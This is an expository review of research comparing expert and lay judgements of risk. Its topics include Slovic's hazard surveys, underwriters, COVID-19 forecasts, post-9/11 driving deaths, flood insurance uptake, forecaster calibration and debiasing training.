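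The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths more closely than the lay groups' ratings did. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards and compared them with each group's average ratings. Wright and colleagues give the correlations as 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Based on the squares of these correlations, annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the lay groups'.

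The best-known disagreement was over nuclear power, which the League members and the students ranked as the riskiest item and the experts ranked 20th. The experts thought that surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier than lay people did, and that police work and mountain climbing were safer. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, and thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other lay groups did.

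### Whether the public was answering a different question

The simplest explanation for the difference between expert and public risk judgements is that the experts knew how many people each hazard kills and the public didn't. The public's estimates for a bad year support this. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if next year were disastrous, and more than 25% gave answers implying at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a large official analysis, had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a year with 100 reactors running.

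Slovic and his colleagues preferred another interpretation, that lay people meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths. Their best evidence is that the League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 items in an ordinary year, yet ranked it as the riskiest. They were apparently thinking about what might happen in the worst year. Whether a disaster that kills 10,000 people at once is worse than 10,000 separate deaths is a question of values, on which reactor experts have no special authority.

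This interpretation has limits. The instructions mentioned the risk of dying across American society, so people who gave weight to other things were partly ignoring the question. The potential for disaster also mattered for few of the other hazards. An estimate of 100,000 deaths in a bad year is a factual claim and may be far too high, whatever the person values.

That figure is hard to check because the disaster had not happened, so there were no deaths to count. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that the official estimates also depended on judgement. Analysts had to decide which chains of failures to include, and could miss one or overlook a single cause that would disable several backup systems together. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow. The physicist John Holdren went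 further and argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is far greater than the tiny accident probability it produces. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the gap between experts and the public does not show which of them is right.

The source of the death figures also weakens the correlation of 0.92 as evidence that the experts judged risk accurately. The figures for commercial aviation and handguns came from counts of victims, but those for power plants came from uncertain technical estimates. For hazards like power plants, the comparison measures how closely the experts agreed with other experts.

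### Nine studies and almost no answers to check them against

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' risk judgements with the public's. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public, or even differently. Researchers had for years taken it as settled that experts were more accurate.

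The other eight studies tested specialists such as toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists, and most concluded that experts see less risk than the public does. But in the original study, the experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the lay groups did. In another, undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did, and in a third, managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw the hazards there much as lay people did.

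Only the original study measured accuracy, so the belief that experts are more accurate depended on 15 people. Wright and colleagues doubt that these people were truly expert, since nobody is likely to have specialist knowledge of nuclear power, mountain climbing *and* spray cans. The study compared them with lay people who may not have realised that accuracy would be judged by the number of deaths.

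Rowe and Wright also found that social and demographic differences distorted the more recent studies. Men, for example, tend to rate hazards as less risky than women do. If most of the engineers in a study are men and half of the public sample are women, the engineers will probably give lower ratings even if their training taught them nothing about the hazard.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about chemical risks. The two groups differed greatly, but toxicologists in industry, universities and government also differed from one another, and toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. A member of the public who doubts a safety verdict based on animal tests is therefore not necessarily ignorant.

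The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has criticised the rating surveys. Researchers usually average each group's ratings of a hazard before they look for correlations, which cancels out most of the differences between people. Dread can then predict the averages almost perfectly even if it predicts one person's ratings poorly. When Sjöberg analysed individuals' ratings, the usual qualities, such as dread and novelty, explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. He also thinks novelty matters little and that the surveys measured dread badly.

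The same criticism applies to the 0.92 figure, which is based on the average judgements of 15 people. Averaging removes a lot of random error, so a single expert would probably have done worse.

Sjöberg reports that experts see risks much as the public does, except for the risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate much lower. The experts may know those risks better, but they may also want to believe that they do their jobs well, and people who think nuclear power is dangerous are unlikely to become nuclear engineers. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations without a correct answer to compare the ratings with.

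### Life underwriters against students

In 1978, when the death-frequency study came out, the psychologist James Shanteau suggested repeating it with people who deal with causes of death at work, such as life insurance analysts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) did this in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, comparing university students with life underwriters, who decide whether an insurer should cover an applicant and on what terms. They asked about frequencies of death because the word "risk" is ambiguous.

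Students and underwriters estimated two probabilities for each cause of death: the chance of dying from it, and the chance that it kills someone it happens to. A rare disease that kills most of its victims has a low first probability and a high second one. Both groups ranked the causes well on each probability, but their estimates were too high. The students' estimates were no worse than the underwriters'.

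The underwriters did better at judging how many times more likely one cause was to kill than another, and their ratios were significantly closer to the truth. Professional experience reduced the error a little, but both groups still underestimated the differences between causes, the same compression that appears in the 1978 estimates.

A less familiar finding is that the students and underwriters overestimated the chance of dying from almost every cause, not only the rare ones. The Oregon surveys used different questions, which may explain why their results differed. The difference is another reason to distrust general claims that people exaggerate or underrate danger.

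The test was fairer than the one in the 1970s because it gave the underwriters a task close to their work. The chief underwriter said that the essence of his daily work was judging how deadly a condition is for someone who has it. But underwriters rarely have to estimate how many people in the whole population die of a condition, so the match was imperfect.

### When experience teaches good judgement

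Underwriters assess applicants for years yet learn surprisingly little about the probabilities. Fergus Bolger and George Wright had proposed an explanation in 1994, after reviewing studies of expert judgement, six in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly. They argued that experts perform well only when two conditions hold. The task must match the expert's work, including the form of the answer, because someone who never bets may be bad at expressing an opinion as odds. The task must also be learnable, meaning that it provides the data and prompt feedback a person needs to learn to judge well. If either condition fails, experts will do about as badly as novices.

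Weather forecasters meet both conditions and are the standard example of good calibration. Underwriters don't meet the second. Their employers judge trainees by how closely they agree with senior underwriters, so trainees learn any errors that the seniors share. Underwriters also learn slowly, if at all, from outcomes. If an underwriter accepts a bad risk, the customer may not die until 20 years into a 25-year policy, and even then one death doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

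Experience can also confirm a mistaken judgement. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn about a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They tip badly, and he concludes that he judges people well. He never sees what they would have left after good service. Similarly, a safety inspector who closes every plant that looks dangerous never learns which ones would have run safely.

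Frequent feedback does not make people well calibrated unless they pay attention to it. In a 1986 study, Wagenaar and Keren found that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than lay people about how often particular hands occur. Dealers have little reason to learn these frequencies, since they play by fixed rules. Bridge players must estimate their chances in order to bid well, and another study by Keren found that expert players' estimates were well calibrated.

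Rare disasters give experts the least chance to learn. In the early 1990s, specialists had no earlier cases to draw on when judging whether people could catch "mad cow disease" from beef. Their predictions were poor, and British politicians quoted them selectively to reassure the public. Experts who judge the risk of major nuclear accidents may get no feedback at all.

Experts don't always notice when a question goes beyond their experience. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1% (0.5⁷).

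Another experiment from the Oregon team is harder for Bolger and Wright's account to explain. Students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for each type of fault and one for "all other problems", and estimated how often each was to blame. Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those faults now belonged under "other", so the estimate for that branch should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only about doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches, though the subject looks learnable, since mechanics find out every day why cars won't start.

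Bolger and Wright could fairly reply that mechanics don't estimate percentages from diagrams in their work, so the task did not suit them. But this reply also shows how easily the account can explain away a failure. Bolger and Wright looked for the two conditions after they knew which experts had done well, and the 2002 paper based its claim that underwriting is hard to learn partly on the underwriters' mediocre results. A stronger test would first rate how learnable several professions are, then measure their members' accuracy. For now, the account is a sensible guide to which experts to trust, well supported by the extreme cases but less so by those in between.

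Ebert and Durbach (2022) found that experienced skiers gave lower danger ratings than non-skiers, but that the skiers' ratings responded more to the fatality rate of the activity and the competence of the person doing it. The lower ratings alone could mean complacency. The sensitivity to fatality rates is better evidence of knowledge because it shows that skiers can distinguish levels of danger.

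### Forecasts of the COVID-19 death toll

Experts had a clearer lead early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, pandemic, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The lay people also took a test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers and probabilities, and the researchers analysed the top quarter separately. These are the median predictions:

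| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The deaths in the first row come from official records, but the other outcomes are estimates based on work by a team at Imperial College London. The experts were closer than the lay people on all four questions, even when the researchers compared them with only the most numerate lay people. But the typical expert expected fewer than half of the deaths that occurred. The median for infections also makes the experts look more accurate than they were, because half of them missed the outcome by at least 5.6 million.

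Lay people thought the virus was more than three times as deadly to an infected Briton as it was, but expected only about one twenty-fifth of the infections that occurred. Their median estimates of 250,000 infections and 40 deaths per 1,000 infected people imply 10,000 deaths, half their median prediction for the death toll. This doesn't mean that any one person was inconsistent, because each median can come from a different person.

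For each figure, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated people would capture three of the four outcomes on average. The experts captured 1.8, the most numerate lay people 0.7 and lay people as a whole 0.5. The method may exaggerate the overconfidence, since people gave their best guess first and may have anchored on it. But professionals commonly give ranges that are too narrow. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of 27 studies, most of which asked experienced professionals about real problems in their own field. In every study, the experts' 90% ranges contained fewer than 90% of the true values.

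Specialists in infectious disease were overconfident as well. In mid-March 2020, 18 American modellers predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The true count, 139,061, exceeded the highest figure that 15 of them had thought possible. But in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, forecasters tended to predict too many deaths. Experts in epidemics therefore repeatedly give ranges that are too narrow, and don't consistently err towards alarm or reassurance.

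The four questions were closely related and all concerned one epidemic, so the study is closer to one test than to four. The experts were volunteers from social media. In another British survey from March 2020, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, healthcare workers predicted the course of the pandemic better than other people, but both groups underestimated it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts' advantage on the death rate may come mostly from having seen the early published estimates. If so, the experts had better information, which a member of the public could get by reading one published estimate.

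### Economists predicting the results of an experiment

The clearest recent evidence that experts predict better than the public comes from outside risk judgement. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 German adults to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending. The main comparison used 1,024 of the adults. In the experiment, people said whether they wanted spending to rise. Some answered without further information, some first learned that Germany spends €7,300 a year per pupil, and some could click to see this figure. The table compares the share who wanted more spending with the average predictions.

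| Version of the survey | Actual share | Economists' prediction | Public's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see the spending | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The economists' predictions were closer every time, though still 10 to 19 points too low. The economists also expected the information to reduce support by 16 points, close to the true 18, while the public expected 6. With the version that included a link, support was 5 points lower than with no information. The public came closer here, predicting 7 points while the economists predicted 12, but this was probably luck, because the public expected small differences everywhere.

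Economists who specialised in education did no better than the others. Nearly half of the professors said they had reasoned out their answer, whereas 57% of the public relied on gut feeling. Lay people's average prediction rose only from 47% to 53% when they were told that 78% had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before, even though 78% was almost exactly right.

These people were predicting other people's opinions, not how likely or how large a harm was, so they were not judging a risk. The result shows that academic training can help people estimate an unfamiliar quantity. It fits the idea of learnability reasonably well, because 90% of the professors had published empirical research and would have seen many results of this kind. It provides little evidence about whether the same professors could estimate deaths from a flood or a chemical.

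### Whether better reasoning brings agreement

If the public disagrees with experts mainly because it lacks knowledge and skill, better-informed people should agree more with the experts and with one another. Supporters of nuclear power took this view in the 1970s and wanted to educate the public about the "real" risks. In the COVID-19 study, numerate lay people made forecasts closer to the experts', which fits this view.

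Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found instead that the best-informed Americans were the most divided over climate change. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), he and his colleagues, including Slovic, tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of 1,540 American adults and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People with higher scores were, on average, very slightly less concerned. Concern rose with scores among people with egalitarian and communitarian values and fell among those with hierarchical and individualistic values.

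A survey like this can't show that numeracy causes the division. People who follow politics closely may learn more science and also more about what their side thinks. The study also measured disagreement rather than error, since nobody can check such ratings.

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic addressed both problems in an experiment with 1,111 adults, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw figures like these from an invented trial of a skin cream:

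| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, participants judged from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. Of 298 people who used the cream, 223 improved (75%), compared with 107 of 128 who did not use it (84%), so people did better without it. Most participants got this wrong, as the cream looks effective if one goes by the largest number, 223. The more numerate did better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime results from a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For some, the figures showed that the ban worked, and for others that it failed. Participants were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

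Kahan and his colleagues think that people stop calculating when their first impression pleases them. If it doesn't, they look for a mistake, and numerate people are better at finding one. Greater skill would then help people reject unwelcome evidence without making them more likely to question evidence they like.

Later studies have weakened the claim that numeracy makes this bias worse. In a preregistered replication, with the design and analysis fixed in advance, Persson and colleagues (2021) found no reliable evidence that more numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

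There is better evidence for the division over climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found in a large national survey that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised on climate change, evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of polarisation on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge seems to go with division mainly on the few questions where an opinion shows which political or religious group someone belongs to. Most dangers don't divide people this way, and a person who understands the numbers is more likely to judge the risk correctly.

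## Behaviour and forecasts outside the laboratory

Some evidence about how people judge danger comes from records kept for other purposes. Airline statistics show how far Americans cut back on flying in late 2001, and federal files show how many homeowners let their flood insurance lapse. These records contain only what people did, so researchers have to infer what they believed. Weather forecasters and a few other professionals state probabilities as part of their work, so researchers can check their judgements more directly.

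### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

After the September 11 attacks, US airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argues that many people drove instead and that some of them died on the road. He attributes their choice to the same dread that led people to rate nuclear power as risky in Slovic's surveys. He cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

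He estimated the deaths as follows:

1. For each calendar month, he took the average number of fatal crashes from 1996 to 2000.
2. He added nine crashes a month, because the first eight months of 2001 had run that far above the average.
3. He subtracted the result from the actual counts for October 2001 to September 2002. This left a surplus of 317 crashes in 2001 and 1,188 in 2002, or 1,505 in total.
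4. He multiplied by 1.06, the number of deaths per fatal crash, and got 1,595.

That is about six times the 256 deaths he counted on the four hijacked planes. Driving also grew faster after the attacks. Americans drove 0.9% more in the first eight months of 2001 than in the same months of 2000. Growth then rose to about 3% for a year before falling to 0.5%. In late 2001, growth was highest on rural interstates, at 5.2%, which fits a switch from flying to long drives.

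The weak point is the assumption about what would have happened without the attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 challenge by Su and colleagues. Driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so its growth after the attacks was ordinary, following a period of unusually slow growth. Su and colleagues found no significant national increase in miles driven or road deaths. In the Northeast, where the attacks took place, they did find more deaths and more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. If so, the extra deaths did not result from a misguided attempt to avoid danger.

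Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was largest in states with many miles of highway per person, and only slightly larger in states closer to New York. Deaths increased where driving increased, whatever the distance from New York. This is good evidence that extra driving caused deaths, but it doesn't rule out stress as a cause. In Israel, where people were not driving instead of flying, traffic deaths rose by 69% three days after attacks that killed more than ten people, according to Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents*.

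Extra driving also probably can't account for all 1,595 deaths. Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles a year at the time, and about 1.5 people died per 100 million miles. If the attacks raised driving by 2% for a year, roughly the difference between 2.9% and 0.9%, they added 56 billion miles and about 840 deaths. Interstates are safer than the average road, so switching from flying to driving probably added fewer deaths than that.

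The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan's finding that driving on rural interstates in late 2001 was 4% above the expected level, but deaths there were only 1% above it. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists for a disproportionate share, and few of these victims can have been travelling to another city.

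Estimates of the extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, differ by a factor of three. Gigerenzer's surplus implies about 340, and Sivak and Flannagan estimated 1,018. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends and estimated 327 a month, or about 980 in total. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different numbers of deaths for a normal autumn. An increase is likely, but the widely cited figure of 1,595 is one estimate from a wide range.

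### Whether avoiding planes was irrational

People may have avoided flying for reasons other than fear. Airport security became slower and more unpleasant after the attacks, and Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that his team could not separate fear from inconvenience in its data. A traveller who drove to avoid a two-hour queue might have judged the risk of flying correctly.

After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards made fewer train journeys for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. In July 2005, bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Ayton and colleagues compared the following months with forecasts based on earlier trends. Underground journeys were 7.1% below the forecast, cycling was 10.6% above it, and cyclists suffered 214 more injuries and deaths than expected, an increase of 15.4%. The Underground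 had introduced no new security checks, so inconvenience is unlikely to explain the drop in journeys. The rise in casualties could be due to chance, which alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred.

Fear of another attack was also more reasonable in October 2001 than it looks now. Nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, and 14 weeks after the attacks a man tried to blow up an airliner. Sivak and Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on the scale of 11 September would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. Someone might have expected attacks that often for a few weeks, but this was much harder to believe by March 2002, one of the two months in which Gigerenzer found the largest surplus of crashes.

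All of these studies compare totals, and crash records don't show whether any of the dead had decided against a flight. Statisticians call drawing conclusions about individuals from such totals the ecological fallacy. Jonathan Baron came closer to individual choices by finding that fatal crashes rose more among out-of-state drivers than among local drivers, as one would expect if some of the out-of-state drivers had given up a flight.

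### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. Until 2021 the programme set prices by flood zone and didn't raise them for a house that had flooded, so a price change was unlikely to explain a sudden rise in purchases. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used purchases to track how likely homeowners thought a flood was.

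Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community with the number in the year before a major flood. The number showed no unusual change before the floods. It was 8% above the pre-flood level in the year of the flood and 9% above it a year later. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect it.

At first sight this is a textbook case of availability, with the flood fresh in people's minds and then fading. But Bayes' rule also tells people to raise their estimate after a flood. In the model Gallagher tested, a homeowner's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

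(floods seen + α) / (years observed + α + β)

α and β describe the homeowner's starting belief, which is equivalent to having already seen α floods in α + β years. Suppose α is 1 and β is 9, and two towns have each had 5 floods in 50 years. Residents of both should put the yearly chance of a flood at 6/60, or 10%. The next year one town floods and the other doesn't, and after that both stay dry. The table compares residents who give every year equal weight with residents who give each year 20% less weight than the year after it.

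| | Flooded town, just after | Dry town, just after | Flooded town, nine years later | Dry town, nine years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 11.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Fading memory | 16.0% | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

With full memory, the flood makes a small, lasting difference, while with fading memory it makes a large difference that mostly disappears within nine years. The fading-memory pattern is much closer to what homeowners did. In Gallagher's simulations with the actual flood records, the full-memory model predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline.

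A community's fading memory of floods doesn't necessarily reflect faulty reasoning. About 5.5% of a typical county's residents had moved there within the past year, and newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that a model in which people remember everything since they moved in could also produce the spike and decline in purchases. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing towns, which have more newcomers, but they followed a similar pattern in counties with high and low migration. Old flood records are public, and homeowners who don't look them up may think it isn't worth the trouble.

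The response to television is harder to defend. Communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one increased their purchases by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities. Local stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many flood stories. People far from the flood reacted as strongly as people near it, and they reacted no more when the flooded county had a flood history like their own. Distance and flood history should both matter to someone using the news to learn about the risk to their own house.

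### Rules and prices that also affect insurance

Part of the rise in flood insurance purchases after a disaster doesn't reflect a change in beliefs, because the federal government requires many people who accept disaster aid to buy a policy. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, Kousky (2017) found that purchases on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts rose by 7.2% after a hurricane, but by only 1.5% excluding the policies that aid recipients had to buy. The effect was gone within three years.

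The requirement can't explain why unflooded towns in the same television market bought more insurance, because their residents had no damage to claim for. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, also looked at places where insurance is voluntary and found a 7% rise the year after a flood disaster, which disappeared after five years. It is unclear why this rise is so much larger than Kousky's voluntary figure, though the two studies covered different places and counted voluntary policies differently.

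The best evidence that some people learned from a flood comes from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) compares the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%, with the streets around it. Before the storm, homeowners held about 78 policies per 100 houses inside the zone and about 26 per 100 just outside it. Sandy flooded about 30% of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone. Insurance purchases then rose in both areas. The increase inside the zone disappeared after three years, when the requirement for aid recipients to hold insurance ran out, but the increase just outside the zone lasted about a decade.

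This is roughly what a rational learner would do. People inside the zone already had a map showing they were at risk, so they learned little from one more flood. Many of those just outside had probably assumed they were safe, and found out that they weren't. Cost may have mattered too, since insurance was cheaper outside the zone, and some owners inside it may have been unable to afford policies they wanted to keep.

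The records also don't show whether people buy too little insurance before a flood or too much after it. Gallagher notes that under the old prices most owners paid 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, so a household that could afford the damage might reasonably have gone without insurance. *What's at Stake?* (2024) adds that owners with little equity in their homes buy less flood insurance, because they can default on the mortgage and leave the lender with much of the loss. Even so, *Flood Underinsurance* (2024) estimates that 70% of uninsured households would gain from a policy. People probably buy too little insurance more often than too much, and misjudged risk is probably one of several causes.

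### Professionals whose forecasts someone checked

Stated probabilities avoid much of this guesswork. A calibration table groups forecasts by the probability given and shows how often the event happened in each group. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on 200 days and it rained on 62 of them, the observed rate would be 31%, which is very good. With 200 forecasts, luck alone would usually put a perfectly calibrated forecaster between 24% and 36%, so an observed rate of 28% would not be a sign of bias, but 50% would.

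American weather forecasters have attached probabilities to rain since the 1960s. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked thousands of forecasts issued in Chicago over four years in the 1970s. At nearly every probability level, the share of wet periods was close to the stated probability. Murphy and Winkler also asked forecasters for temperature ranges with a 75% chance of being right. In two experiments, the ranges contained the actual temperature 73% and 79% of the time. The experts who forecast the course of COVID-19 also gave 75% ranges, but theirs contained the outcome only 45% of the time.

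Wright and colleagues report that, in a 1985 comparison by Murphy and Brown, weather forecasters were more accurate than the available statistical methods for certain kinds of weather. Forecasters see the output of statistical models before they decide, so this result suggests that their accuracy does not come from the models alone.

Doctors did far worse in a study that Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead published in 1981. Doctors at a clinic estimated the probability of pneumonia for about 1,500 patients with a cough, and chest X-rays showed which patients had it. Fewer than one in five of the patients given a probability of nearly 90% had pneumonia. Patients with higher estimates did have pneumonia more often, but the estimates were much too high.

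This looks like the error from the mammography problem, made with real patients. Few people with a cough have pneumonia, and its symptoms also fit much more common illnesses. The consequences of a mistake may also have influenced the answers. A missed case can kill, while an unnecessary X-ray does little harm, so a doctor who said "90%" may have meant that the patient needed an X-ray. An X-ray would be sensible even if the chance of pneumonia were 15%. But a colleague or patient who took the 90% literally would have been badly misled.

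Intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in words, which makes their forecasts hard to check. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean better odds. In research on such phrases, the middle half of the probabilities people assigned to "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Since 2015, American analysts have had a scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each tied to a range of probabilities.

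David Mandel and Alan Barnes published the main record of intelligence analysts' accuracy in 2014. They checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events and found that the analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, so events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

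The Canadian analysts did much better than the political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had followed for two decades. One reason may be that analysts partly choose what to forecast. A forecast that a stable government will probably survive the next six months scores well without much insight, and Mandel and Barnes found that easier forecasts were more accurate. Still, the analysts' caution shows that experts are not always overconfident. Training them simply to be less sure of themselves would have made their forecasts worse.

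The blackjack dealers showed that practice alone doesn't make people well calibrated. Wright and colleagues also list professions with good records, including interest-rate forecasters, and others with poor ones, such as clinical psychologists and maize judges.

### How feedback misleads

People often learn only what follows from the action they took, like the waiter who never saw what his neglected customers would have tipped. Suppose that 1,000 people with a cough visit a clinic and 30 of them have pneumonia. The doctor X-rays only the 100 whose chests make a crackling sound. Suppose also that pneumonia is just as common in patients without the sound. The doctor will find 3 cases among the 100, and each will seem to confirm that crackling is a sign of pneumonia. The other 27 cases are among the 900 patients he sent home. Some get better without treatment and some go to another clinic, so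 he never finds out that he missed nine cases in ten.

Acting on a judgement can also change the outcome. If an analyst says there is an 80% chance of a coup and the government arrests the plotters, the forecast will appear to have failed. If a doctor gives antibiotics to everyone he suspects of having pneumonia, most of them will recover, as most people with a cough do anyway, and he may credit his diagnosis. Einhorn and Hogarth, whose work Wright and colleagues summarise, add that people seldom look for evidence against their own judgements and rely on memory to track how often they were right.

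Weather forecasts don't affect the rain, and forecasters see the result whether they said 10% or 90%. They also hear from the public when they are wrong, which Murphy and Brown thought gave them a reason to improve. Blackjack dealers get results just as quickly but make no forecasts to compare them with.

Travellers and homeowners rarely get feedback that would correct a misjudged risk. Someone who drives 1,000 miles to avoid a flight will arrive alive more than 99.99% of the time, and never learns how the flight would have gone. Most homeowners who cancel their flood insurance then have several years without a flood, and each one makes the decision look wise.

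### Comparing professions without random assignment

Weather forecasters may judge risk better than doctors because they get prompt, honest feedback and doctors don't. That explanation fits the idea of learnability, but the records can't prove it, because nobody was randomly assigned to either job. The two jobs attract different people. Rain is also much more common than pneumonia, forecasters start from computer models, and a doctor's mistake can kill a patient. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

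A Dutch study came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. In the early 1980s, forecasters at Zierikzee began to state probabilities for weather such as strong winds and poor visibility, and in the first year these were generally too high. Murphy and Harald Daan then showed the forecasters their results, and their forecasts improved in the second year. But by then the forecasters had also had a year of practice, and there was no comparison group without feedback. Only a trial that gave feedback to a random selection of forecasters, but not the rest, could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

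## Trials of training against particular biases

A trial with random assignment and an untrained group can isolate the effect of training, which professionals' records can't. Psychologists have run dozens of trials of training against particular biases since the early 1980s, but several of the best-known ones lacked one of these features.

### Warnings, coaching and statistics courses

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed early attempts to correct biases in judgement. Most of them targeted overconfidence or hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. He distinguished four methods: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback on their own answers, and coaching them at length. The first two achieved little. Long coaching with personal feedback worked better, but mostly on the kind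 of question people had practised.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, similarly report that in early research, training improved people's reasoning about the problems it covered but often made no difference to new problems unless it was long or people knew they were being tested. Professional skill can be just as narrow. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, point out that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions.

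The American psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had more success when they taught statistics instead of warning people about errors. In a 1986 study, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett phoned students on an introductory statistics course and asked for their opinions about sport, without mentioning the course. They asked, for example, why baseball players who do brilliantly in their first year often do worse in their second. A good answer is that a brilliant year is usually partly luck, which seldom lasts. Students gave such answers more often at the end of the course than at the beginning. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) give effect sizes (d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.42 and 0.48 for two of the sports questions.

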